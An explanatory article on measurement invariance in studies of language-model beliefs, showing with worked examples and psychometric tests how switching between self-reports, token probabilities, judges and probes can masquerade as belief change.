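# Measurement invariance when a language model's beliefs are read in different ways

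## How can a change of instrument look like a change of belief?

A measuring procedure has measurement invariance if it gives equal scores to cases with equal amounts of some quantity, even when the cases come from different groups or dates. Psychologists developed the idea for questionnaires. If men and women with equally severe depression answer an item about crying differently, researchers cannot tell from that item alone which group is more depressed. A similar problem arises when researchers try to find out what a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, believes and whether evidence in the conversation, a user's argument, or further training has changed that belief.

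Researchers can read a model's belief by asking the model, inspecting the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, having another model grade its prose, or fitting a classifier to its internal activity. A channel is one of these methods together with its prompt, scale and scoring rule. A mixed-channel comparison uses one channel before an event and a different one after it. The apparent update is the later score minus the earlier score, whether the difference comes from a change in the belief or from the change of channel. Similarly, a person who weighs 70 kg on a bathroom scale in January and 68 kg on a gym scale in March has an apparent loss of 2 kg, but may have gained weight if the gym scale reads lower than the bathroom scale.

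### One proposition through four channels

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on synthetic documents that supported false claims, such as that the standard oven temperature for a cake is 450°F (it is really 350°F). This claim is a convenient test case because the model can be clearly compared before and after training. The procedures below are real, but the scores are invented for illustration.

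A self-report is the model's own answer when someone asks what it believes or how confident it is. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to give the probability that the answer to a question is "Yes" as one decimal number between 0 and 1. A model might answer the question about cakes with "0.85", which is then its score. The prompt counts as part of the channel because small changes in wording can change the number. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and got 3%. In a separate chat they asked whether the death toll would reach four figures, and got 10%. With the same two wordings, the answer from Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, fell from 20% to 10%. The answers were randomly sampled, so chance may explain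 part of either gap.

A token-probability reading measures confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, rather than from a number it writes. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a model told to answer "Yes" or "No" gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.06, with the rest spread over other openings. Filbry and colleagues rescale the two to sum to 1, so "Yes" gets 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists other scoring rules: the likelihood of a whole answer, the same likelihood adjusted for length, and inverse perplexity, a related average.

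Two confidence scores can share a range of 0 to 1 without being comparable. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gives each forecast two confidence scores. One is a rating of how likely the event is, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other is the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. Because this average concerns the wording of the answer, a firm "No" can score as high on it as a firm "Yes".

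A judge is a second language model that reads the first model's text and scores the belief it expresses. Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model open-ended questions and had Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, decide whether each answer matched the true temperature or the false one. They discarded ambiguous answers. If 4 of 40 answers are ambiguous and 27 of the remaining 36 favour 450°F, the score is 27/36, or 0.75.

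A probe is a small classifier, or a direction, that researchers fit to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes before its output. Slocum and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the activations at one layer, using 200 true and false multiple-choice items on general knowledge. They turned each question about the implanted claim into two statements, one with the false answer and one with the true. A question counted towards the belief score only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Twelve such questions out of 20 give a score of 0.60.

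| Channel | Raw result | Score | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model writes "0.85" | 0.85 | A stated probability |
| Token probability | "Yes" 0.54, "No" 0.06 | 0.90 | The share of "Yes" in the two |
| Judge | 27 of 36 gradable answers favour 450°F | 0.75 | A rate over answers |
| Probe | 450°F passes as true in 12 of 20 questions | 0.60 | A rate over questions |

The same model, unchanged, could produce all four scores. The judge and the probe give rates, which differ from degrees of belief. A model with a confidence of 0.6 in 450°F on every question might favour 450°F in every answer, giving a rate of 1.00.

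Some probes don't share a range with the self-report. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tracks states such as wellbeing by projecting activations onto a direction. The projection has no natural zero or maximum, so the paper reports its changes in standard deviations. The self-report runs from 0 to 9 and is scored as the average of the ten digits, weighted by their token probabilities, so a model that splits its probability equally between "7" and "8" scores 7.5. A researcher would have to convert one measure into the other's units before subtracting them.

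That weighted average also shows why the scoring rule belongs in the definition of a channel, because it starts from a self-report question but is computed from token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares the two ways of scoring a stated confidence. The numbers the models wrote took at most 12 distinct values, while scores computed from the digits' token probabilities took at least 630.

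### What "belief" stands for

As a working device, we suppose that the channels reflect a latent belief θ (theta), an unobserved degree of belief between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do the same in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where they call the quantity z. They put sixteen prompts to a model about each of several hundred cases, infer one number per case, and test how well that number predicts the model's other answers. For the most capable models, it predicts them well. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such a model really has beliefs, and the algebra below does not depend on the answer.

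Other papers distinguish beliefs from readouts differently. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats probabilities before and after evidence strictly as outputs of the elicitation procedure, with no inner state behind them. This position is consistent, but it makes a mixed-channel comparison harder to defend because the two procedures then have no common quantity to measure. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes the probability a model reports from the subjective belief that drives its choices. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which two states hold the same belief only if they agree in every readout, both now and after the same new evidence. By that standard, θ describes a belief's current level but not how firmly the model holds it. Whether a single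 θ exists, and what philosophers would require of it, are separate questions.

### The measurement model

The simplest link between a latent belief and a score is a straight line:

score = offset + slope × θ + noise

The channel offset is the score the channel would give at θ = 0, and the channel slope is the number of points the score gains per point of latent belief. A channel with offset 0 and slope 1 reproduces θ exactly, apart from noise, which is the variation between readings when θ doesn't change.

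Call the channel before the event A and the channel after it B, and leave the noise aside for a moment. The two readings are

A before = offset of A + slope of A × θ before

B after = offset of B + slope of B × θ after

Subtract the upper line from the lower one, then add and subtract slope of B × θ before. The apparent update falls into three parts:

B after − A before = (offset of B − offset of A) + (slope of B − slope of A) × θ before + slope of B × (θ after − θ before)

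Only the last part contains a change in the model, so the other two would be there even if nothing had happened between the readings. The part with the slopes also depends on the initial belief, so the same change of channel shifts the readings of a weak belief and a strong one by different amounts.

In this example, a self-report has offset 0.20 and slope 0.80, and a probe has offset −0.05 and slope 1.00. The belief, θ, stays at 0.60. The self-report before the event reads 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68, and the probe after it reads −0.05 + 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.55. This looks like an update of −0.13, although the belief has not changed. The difference in offsets contributes −0.25, and the difference in slopes contributes 0.20 × 0.60 = +0.12.

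If the event raises θ from 0.60 to 0.70, the probe reads 0.65 afterwards. The reading falls by 0.03, from 0.68 to 0.65, although the belief rose by 0.10. In the three-part formula, this is −0.25 + 0.12 + 0.10 = −0.03. If the latent belief had risen by 0.13, the apparent update would have been zero, and a reader would have concluded that the event had no effect.

### The gap in the first state

The straight line is an assumption, and the central point holds without it. Suppose someone had also read channel B before the event. Then, by arithmetic alone,

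B after − A before = (B after − B before) + (B before − A before)

The left-hand bracket compares B with itself. The right-hand bracket compares the two channels in the first state, before anything has happened, so it can't include a change of belief. This gap between the channels is the artifact. In the example, the artifact is 0.55 − 0.68 = −0.13, and the change within the probe is +0.10.

The full set of readings in the example looks like this:

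| | Before (θ = 0.60) | After (θ = 0.70) | Change within the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report (A) | 0.68 | 0.76 | +0.08 |
| Probe (B) | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| Gap, probe minus self-report | −0.13 | −0.11 | |

A mixed-channel comparison uses one diagonal of the table. A study that starts with the probe and ends with the self-report uses the other diagonal. Its readings go from 0.55 to 0.76, an apparent rise of 0.21, which is more than twice the true rise. The same model and event thus yield a change of −0.03 or +0.21, depending on the order of the channels.

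There is a choice hidden in the identity. It takes B as the reference for the change and so measures the artifact before the event. One can just as well take A as the reference:

B after − A before = (A after − A before) + (B after − A after)

The change is then +0.08 and the artifact −0.11, which again sum to −0.03. Both versions are correct. Their artifacts differ by the difference in slopes times the change in θ, here 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and are equal when the slopes are equal or the belief does not change. A study that reports an artifact should therefore name its reference channel.

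It should also report the artifact in points rather than as a percentage of the apparent update. Percentages work tolerably when the artifact and the change in the model have the same sign, but here the signs are opposite. The artifact is −0.13 out of a total of −0.03, or 433% of the apparent update, and the change in the model makes up −333%. With the self-report as reference, the figures become 367% and −267%. If the belief had risen by 0.13, the total would be zero and the percentages would be undefined.

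### Two kinds of invariance

The example breaks invariance across channels, the condition that the same latent belief yields the same score in two channels, possibly after conversion. Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers give different numbers, but their readings can be compared because the formula that links them is known. The self-report and the probe in the example are also linked by a formula, probe = 1.25 × self-report − 0.30, which converts the earlier 0.68 into 0.55. Comparing 0.55 with 0.65 then gives the correct rise of 0.10. In practice, nobody knows the formula beforehand. A fixed correction would not replace it, because the gap between the two scores in the example runs from −0.25 at θ = 0 to −0.05 at θ = 1.

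Invariance across occasions is a separate condition, which requires that one channel turn latent belief into a score in the same way before and after the event. The difference "B after − B before" measures a change of belief only if this condition holds. If the event alters the offset or slope of B, the three-part formula applies again, with B as it was before the event in place of A. Using one channel throughout removes the gap between channels but does not solve this problem.

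Slocum and colleagues report a small example. When asked open-ended questions about claimed events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end), the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time, and the trained model about 20%. The judge's score covers only the questions that got an answer. The score before training therefore rests on a smaller selection of answers than the score after it, even though the judge and questions stayed the same. Slocum and colleagues disclose this, and it need not have biased their result much, but a reader who sees only the two scores would take them for the same measurement.

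Agreement between two channels doesn't imply that they measure change correctly, or vice versa. Two channels may agree perfectly before a round of training and drift together during it, so that they still agree afterwards but both mismeasure the change in θ. They may also differ by a constant 0.13 for years while each tracks every change in θ.

### Why two readings cannot settle it

With A before and B after, and nothing else, the change in belief is not identifiable. Different histories fit the same pair of numbers equally well, and no analysis can choose between them. Here are three histories behind the readings 0.68 and 0.65:

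| What happened | Self-report | Probe | θ before | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief rose | 0.20 + 0.80θ | −0.05 + 1.00θ | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The belief stayed the same | 0.20 + 0.80θ | 0.05 + 1.00θ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The belief fell | θ | θ | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Even without noise, the two readings give only two equations for six unknowns: two offsets, two slopes and two values of θ. Some of these unknowns can be fixed by convention, because θ has no scale of its own. Smolin and Wilder set the scale so that the average stated probability equals the latent belief. Doing the same here would give the self-report an offset of 0 and a slope of 1, and the earlier value of θ would be 0.68. The later reading would still give one equation with three unknowns.

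More data of the same kind cannot separate a change of belief from a change of instrument, because the mean over a thousand propositions follows the same equation as a single one. Regressing the later probe scores on the earlier self-reports does not help either. If the event raised every belief by the same amount, the intercept of the fitted line would combine that rise with the difference between the offsets. The missing information has to come from the design of the study. For instance, researchers can collect a bridge sample, a set of cases read with both channels while the model is in the same state. Even then, asking the model a question can change its state, an effect known as reactivity.

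### Ceilings, scales and noise

Real channels are not linear, and many self-reports have a ceiling. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that six of seven small open models gave a confidence of 95% or more on over 87% of the trials with a usable answer. Larger models also report very high confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Across six models, the three most common values covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of answers, and the models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers.

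When a channel is saturated, or at its ceiling, its readings barely change as the belief changes. A belief can rise from 0.80 to 0.95, for example, while the self-report stays at 95. If a study uses a saturated channel first, almost any graded channel used later will give a lower reading, and beliefs will appear to have weakened. Reversing the order will make them appear to have strengthened.

Dai and Wang also show how a change of scale alone can distort a measurement. They convert each answer to a number between 0 and 1 by its position between the lowest and highest permitted numbers. When they raised the lower limit from 0 to 60, the models' answers still clustered near the top. An answer of 90 becomes 0.90 on the scale from 0 to 100, but (90 − 60) / 40 = 0.75 on the scale from 60 to 100. A study that switched between these scales would record a fall of 0.15 even though the model gave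 the same answer both times.

Curved scales are harder to notice. In the statistical model that Smolin and Wilder fit, the probability that the language model answers yes to a decision is linear in its latent belief only when both are converted to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each prompt has its own intercept and slope on that scale. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2, a latent belief of 0.60 gives a probability of 0.69 and a belief of 0.70 gives 0.84, so a rise of 0.10 appears as 0.15. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 appears as a rise from 0.988 to 0.997, or about 0.01. An offset and slope estimated from moderate beliefs on the probability scale will therefore mislead for strong ones.

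Some researchers therefore report changes in log-odds from the start. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives differences in stated belief in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. The choice of scale can reverse the direction of an average change. Suppose one belief goes from 0.50 to 0.60 and another from 0.99 to 0.95. In probabilities, the changes are +0.10 and −0.04, and the average belief rises by 0.03. In decibans, they are +1.8 and −7.2, and the average falls by 2.7. Researchers ought to choose the scale before they look at the data. Straight-line algebra works on either scale, as long as the lines are straight on that scale.

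Noise is the most familiar of these problems and probably the least serious for mixed comparisons, but it is still large. Smolin and Wilder sampled several written chains of reasoning for the same case, then several probability estimates from each chain. About half of the variance in a case's estimates came from differences between chains. They interpret this as belief developing during reasoning, and in that sense the model may well hold different beliefs in separate runs. For a researcher who compares one fresh run before an event with another after it, the effect is the same as noise, because the two readings could differ widely even if the event had not happened.

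If the two readings in the worked example are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the fall of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Averaged over 400 such cases, the fall has a standard error of about 0.0035 and is more than eight standard errors from zero, but it is still in the wrong direction. A large sample reduces the noise but not the gap between the channels, so the false conclusion becomes highly statistically significant.

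Noise biases the results when it affects which cases enter the study. Researchers who want to weaken strong beliefs may pick propositions on which the self-report is above 0.90. Some of these qualify only because noise raised the first reading, so a second reading will tend to be lower even if nothing is done to weaken the belief. In a mixed-channel comparison, this regression to the mean adds to the gap between the channels, and the two are hard to tell apart.

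### When the channel follows the model

Researchers often have to change instruments because a newer model doesn't return the token probabilities that an older one did. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which commercial models return token log-probabilities to users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its successors from 3.0 Pro on did not. Anthropic's Claude models never have. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most 5, and only in some configurations. A researcher using token probabilities to track Gemini's beliefs from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro would have had to switch to another method. Even the cut from 20 tokens to 5 can matter, because "No" may drop off the list and leave nothing to rescale the probability of "Yes" against.

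When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning ends in a clear yes, the token "Yes" is nearly certain to follow. The token's probability then has little to do with any doubt the model had earlier, so it makes sense to ask such a model to state a probability as a number.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the channel varies in this way with the thing under comparison. Filbry and colleagues ask how closely language models follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In one test, the model plays 20 Questions to identify an animal. After every answer, it scores how well each candidate animal fits the history so far. For non-reasoning models, the researchers take the score from the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Reasoning models get a different prompt and state the two probabilities as numbers.

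The paper tests five models without reasoning and three of them again with it, and reasoning brought the updates much closer to Bayes' rule in all three. The algebra for comparing two dates also applies to these two conditions, with "reasoning off" as before and "reasoning on" as after. The paper assigns one channel to "non-reasoning models" and the other to "reasoning models", but does not state which it uses for a model whose reasoning mode is off. If it uses token probabilities, the improvement in 20 Questions combines better updating with a change of instrument. It would be hard to guess how much each contributes, because the channel affects the model's distribution, the benchmark, and the list of animals under consideration. The Bayesian benchmark in this game is built from the model's own likelihood judgments, which are read through the same two channels, and any animal whose score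 drops below 0.2 is removed from the game.

The paper's other test, ProteinWorld, avoids this difficulty because every model states its probabilities as numbers, with or without reasoning. The test uses fictional proteins with fully specified statistics, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model. Reasoning helped even more there, bringing the distance from the correct distribution close to zero in the simple version. This comparison within one channel supports the claim that reasoning improves belief updating. How much it improves updating in 20 Questions is less certain. Running the three models with reasoning off and stated probabilities would show how much of the gain there comes from the channel.

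## What do psychometric invariance tests check, and do they apply to one model read in several ways?

One score from each channel is not enough to tell a change of belief from a change of instrument. Psychologists use several items, which are questions or tasks meant to reflect the same latent quantity. If one item moves differently from the rest between two groups, dates or channels, they know that the measurement has changed. If all the items move together, they cannot tell whether the measurement or the quantity itself has changed. This limit matters more for a mixed-channel comparison than for most questionnaires, because a new channel can easily shift every item at once.

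The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models. With X for the score, θ for the latent variable and g for the group, it is

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

If invariance holds, cases with the same θ have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in θ, and researchers usually run the test because they want to measure that difference. The letter g can also stand for an occasion or a method. *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions* (Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen, 2026) mentions time points and test modes, such as paper and computer, alongside groups, and a channel is a kind of test mode.

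### Four levels of invariance

Researchers seldom test the whole distribution. They usually fit a one-factor model, which gives each item its own straight line:

x_j = τ_j + λ_j θ + δ_j

Here x_j is the score on item j, τ_j is its intercept, λ_j is its loading, and δ_j is a residual containing noise and anything specific to the item. The intercept and loading correspond to the channel offset and channel slope, but each wording of a question has its own pair. Each successive level of invariance requires more of these parameters to be equal.

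| Level | What must be equal | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which latent variable | No scores yet, only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ_j | Variances, and changes measured within each group or channel |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ_j | Averages of the latent variable |
| Strict | Also the variances of the residuals δ_j | Averages, and the amount of noise in the scores |

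Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance because a group's mean score on item j equals τ_j plus λ_j times its mean θ. If the intercept τ_j differs between two groups with the same mean θ, their mean scores will differ too.

Metric invariance is enough to compare changes in belief across methods, as long as each change is measured with a single method. Suppose a self-report and a probe both had a slope of 1.00, with offsets of 0.20 and −0.05. A rise in belief of 0.10 would raise either score by 0.10, so an update measured with the self-report in one study could be compared with an update measured with the probe in another. But subtracting a self-report taken before the update from a probe reading taken after it would give 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, because the offsets differ by 0.25.

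The equations change slightly for ratings with only a few categories. Statisticians assume that a continuous response lies behind the rating, and that the rating changes category when this response crosses a threshold. Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts. Language models mostly give ordinal answers of this kind, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) treats equal thresholds as the usual standard for comparing models' average scores with people's.

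### How researchers test the levels

The four models are nested, meaning each is a special case of the one before it. Researchers fit the configural model first, then constrain the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the residual variances, checking at each step how much worse the model fits. The chi-square statistic measures the distance between the data and what the model implies, and a significant rise counts against the new constraint. In large samples, however, even trivial differences are significant.

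Most researchers therefore also look at indices of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which all items are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. A perfect score on either is 0. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, gives common limits but notes that there is no consensus on the best indices or limits. CFI may fall by up to 0.010 and RMSEA may rise by up to 0.015. SRMR may rise by up to 0.030 at the metric step and 0.010 at the scalar step.

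The choice can decide the result. *Numeracy and COVID-19* compares questionnaire data across countries, and its fit statistics imply these changes:

| Step | Rise in chi-square (12 degrees of freedom) | Fall in CFI | Rise in RMSEA | Rise in SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural to metric | 28.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Metric to scalar | 117.4 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.011 |

With 12 degrees of freedom, a rise in chi-square above about 21 is significant at the 5% level, so the chi-square difference test rejects invariance at both steps. CFI is within its limit at both steps. At the scalar step, RMSEA is exactly at its limit and SRMR is just over its own.

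The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argue that the tests penalise concepts on which groups really differ. If a group's answers crowd near one end of a scale, they vary little, and low variation produces low correlations and low loadings. A language model's self-report that sits near its ceiling could fail the metric test for the same reason. Defenders of the tests reply to Welzel and colleagues that any outside check on such a concept already assumes comparable scores.

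### Items that behave differently

Item response theory approaches the problem one item at a time. It replaces the straight line with a curve for the probability of an answer, for example

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the value of θ at which yes and no are equally likely, and the discrimination a is the steepness of the curve. Here θ has no upper or lower limit. An item shows differential item functioning if people from different groups with the same θ have different probabilities of saying yes.

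Suppose that a is 1 in both groups but b is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. At θ = 0, the probabilities of a yes are 0.50 and 0.38, and the second group is less likely to say yes at every other level too. Psychologists call this uniform differential functioning, and it corresponds to a failure of scalar invariance. Now suppose that b is 0 in both groups but a is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The first group is more likely to say yes at θ = −1 (0.27 versus 0.12) but less likely at θ = 1 (0.73 versus 0.88), so the curves cross. This is non-uniform differential functioning, and it corresponds to a failure of metric invariance.

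If only a few items have parameters that differ between groups, researchers can settle for partial invariance, where they let those parameters vary and keep the others equal. The remaining items, called anchors, define the common scale, so the quality of the comparison depends on them.

Factor analysis and item response theory can give very different results on the same data. Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen applied both to 33 questionnaire scales from an international study of computer literacy, with 132,889 students and 60,835 teachers in 32 education systems. In the factor analysis, 19 scales failed even the configural test and only one reached scalar invariance. Under the more flexible of two item response models, 31 of the 33 passed. Baghaei and colleagues point out that the methods test different things. Factor analysis imposes a series of constraints on the whole model, so small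 misfits across the 32 systems add up. The item response analysis measures how far each item's curve in each country departs from a common curve.

The result also depends on the limit. An item failed if that departure exceeded 0.25, although the researchers who proposed the statistic recommended 0.10. In the published figures, the largest departure in each of the 33 scales is above 0.10, so under the stricter limit every scale would contain at least one item that failed in at least one country. A report that a set of belief measures "passed an invariance test" should therefore name the method and the limit.

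### True change, recalibration and redefinition

When the same people answer the same items twice, g is the occasion and researchers test longitudinal invariance. In 1976, the organisational researcher Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues distinguished three sources of apparent change. Alpha change is a real change in the quantity, measured on a constant scale. Beta change is recalibration, in which the respondent uses the scale differently. Gamma change is redefinition, in which the respondent understands the concept itself differently. Health researchers call beta and gamma change response shift. For example, a patient who has lived with a serious illness for a year may rate a pain as 4 that they would earlier have rated as 7.

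All three kinds of change have plausible counterparts in a language model. New evidence may lower its confidence in a claim, which is alpha change. Further training may teach it to hedge, so that it writes 0.70 where it used to write 0.90 for the same belief, which is recalibration. Training may also lead it to treat "Is this claim credible?" as a question about who made the claim, which is redefinition. In the factor model, recalibration usually appears as a change in intercepts or loadings, and redefinition as a change in which items load on the same factor.

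*Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (Proust-Lima, Philipps and colleagues, 2021) builds response shift into an item response model and applies the model to seven questions about depression, answered by patients with kidney failure on a transplant waiting list. All seven questions share one curve for depression over time. Each question may also drift by its own amount, but these drifts must sum to zero. Without such a constraint, one could add any amount to the shared curve, subtract it from every question's drift, and fit the data equally well.

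The constraint is harmless as mathematics but it hides an assumption. Suppose that a researcher reads a model's belief with four wordings of a question, each with a slope of 1, and that after training the scores rise by 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Rise in belief | Shift in the first three wordings | Shift in the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts must sum to zero | 0.10 | −0.05 each | +0.15 |
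| The first three are anchors | 0.05 | 0 | +0.20 |
| The fourth is the anchor | 0.25 | −0.20 each | 0 |

Researchers looking for partial invariance will usually choose the second account because it changes the fewest items. But if training made the model more cautious in its answers to three of the wordings, the third account is correct, and the test has flagged the only sound item. If all four scores had risen by 0.10, researchers would have seen no sign of a response shift in the data, even if recalibration had caused the whole rise.

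### A four-week test with people

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) used an invariance test in a study of persuasion. The study followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with a chatbot in spring 2025. Each participant kept the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large). Before each conversation, participants answered questions about their trust in language models and their need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of demanding thought. The researchers dropped one of the eight trust items because it fitted badly, and kept all six on need for cognition. They then tested both scales for invariance across the four weeks.

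| Scale | Level | CFI | Change in CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (7 items) | Configural | 0.891 | | 0.110 |
| | Metric | 0.918 | +0.027 | 0.093 |
| | Scalar | 0.908 | −0.010 | 0.089 |
| Need for cognition (6 items) | Configural | 0.945 | | 0.085 |
| | Metric | 0.955 | +0.010 | 0.075 |
| | Scalar | 0.944 | −0.011 | 0.073 |

CFI can rise when constraints are added because its formula favors models with fewer parameters. Carrillo and colleagues accept a fall in CFI of up to 0.011, so both scales pass the scalar test. Under the more common limit of 0.010, need for cognition would narrowly fail. The trust scale has a more serious weakness because its configural model fits poorly. Baghaei and colleagues require a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.10 at this stage, and the trust scale meets neither requirement. Carrillo and colleagues attribute the high RMSEA to the model's complexity.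 The trust scale's later passes therefore show only that adding constraints did not make a doubtful model fit much worse.

Some participants may also have redefined the concept. At the start, 69 of the 770 (9%) had never heard of language models. The researchers left them out of the first analysis of the trust scale, reasoning that nobody can report an attitude to an unknown technology, but the four-week test covers the full sample. After one conversation, these people had something to trust or distrust. An index of overall fit could easily fail to detect a change in what the items meant to such a small group.

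The test does not cover the measures of persuasion. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Each rating is a single item, so there are no other items to compare it with. A participant in the third week might take "initial arguments" to mean those of that day or those of the first week, and researchers could not tell which from a fit index. The same problem arises when a researcher asks a language model for its confidence with one fixed prompt.

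### Separating the trait from the method

Invariance tests usually compare groups or dates within one method. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to compare methods. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and examine all the correlations. If a method adds something of its own to every score, two different traits will correlate merely because the same method measured them, an effect known as shared method variance.

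For a language model, one trait could be how true the model takes a claim to be, and the other could be how familiar the claim is to it. A self-report and a probe could each measure both traits across the same few hundred claims. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself.

| | Truth, self-report | Familiarity, self-report | Truth, probe | Familiarity, probe |
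|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, self-report | (0.85) | | | |
| Familiarity, self-report | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Truth, probe | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Familiarity, probe | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The two measures of truth correlate at 0.50, well above the 0.25 between measures that share neither trait nor channel, which is some evidence that both channels pick up truth. But truth and familiarity correlate at 0.60 when both are read through the same channel, so here sharing a channel raises the correlation more than sharing a trait does.

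If traits are unrelated to methods, and each kind of influence is equally strong in all four measures, the trait accounts for 50% of the variance in each score, because the trait is all the two channels share when they measure the same thing. The method accounts for 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, or 35%, and the remaining 15% is noise. Real estimates need fewer such assumptions but more data, typically three traits and three methods.

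Method variance can distort an update even when the channel stays the same. Training a model on documents that repeat a false claim makes the claim more familiar. If a probe for truth partly responds to familiarity, its reading will rise whether or not the model has come to represent the claim as true. The matrix can help find this kind of problem, but it cannot show that two channels are interchangeable. Correlations don't depend on offsets or units, so adding 0.25 to every probe score would leave the matrix unchanged but invalidate a mixed-channel comparison.

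### From people to propositions

In a psychologist's data, each row is a person and each column is an item. For a single model, each row can be a proposition and each column a paraphrase read through one channel, so 200 propositions, four paraphrases and two channels give a table with 200 rows and eight columns. A loading then describes how strongly the values in a column vary with differences in belief between propositions, rather than with differences between people.

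The usual invariance test for several groups assumes that each row of data belongs to only one group. Here every proposition is measured in both channels, the model's answers and its activations, just as each person in a longitudinal study is measured on both dates. The longitudinal version of the test is therefore appropriate. It gives each channel its own latent factor and lets the two factors correlate. The residuals for the same paraphrase may also correlate, since an awkward wording can affect both the answer and the activations. Treating the channels as independent groups ignores these correlations and produces incorrect standard errors.

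Studying one model also has an advantage over comparing human groups. If researchers read both channels while the model is in the same state, and both reflect the same θ, they can set the mean and variance of θ equal across the channels. Any overall gap must then come from the instruments. A mixed-channel study has no same-state readings to justify this step. Suppose that its probe after the event reads 0.13 lower than its self-report before it on every paraphrase, with the same slopes. The scalar model will fit perfectly and the analysis will attribute the gap to a 0.13 fall in belief, so a good fit does not justify a mixed-channel comparison.

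Channels with different units also fail, because a self-report from 0 to 9 and a projection in standard deviations cannot have equal loadings and intercepts as they stand, although a bridge sample may yield a formula that links them. Standardising each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 puts them in the same units, but if researchers do this separately before and after the event, they remove the average change they wanted to measure.

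Lin says that measurement invariance is "not applicable" to a study that evaluates a single model, but may be necessary when scores come from several models, several versions of one model, or systematically different sets of prompts. Elsewhere in the article, Lin treats comparisons between prompt variants or versions as questions of reliability and stability. For belief change, the first position is safer, because a model before and after training is two versions, and subtracting their scores requires invariance across occasions. High reliability would not establish invariance, since each version could give stable answers on a different scale.

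Even after the rows and columns are renamed, a slope estimated across propositions at one date may not describe what happens when the belief in one proposition changes. A self-report may separate well-known truths from obvious falsehoods very well and still barely change when a conversation weakens one particular belief. To test how scores respond to changes in belief, researchers have to change beliefs by known amounts, or at least in a known order, and check whether the scores change accordingly.

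### What counts as a respondent

Many studies instead treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times with random sampling switched on. The answers to 18 items never varied, so the researchers had to drop those items before they could estimate any loadings. The loadings for the remaining items describe which random fluctuations occur together in one model. They call treating a model as a population "disputable" and consider it an open question whether to treat it as an individual, a population or something else.

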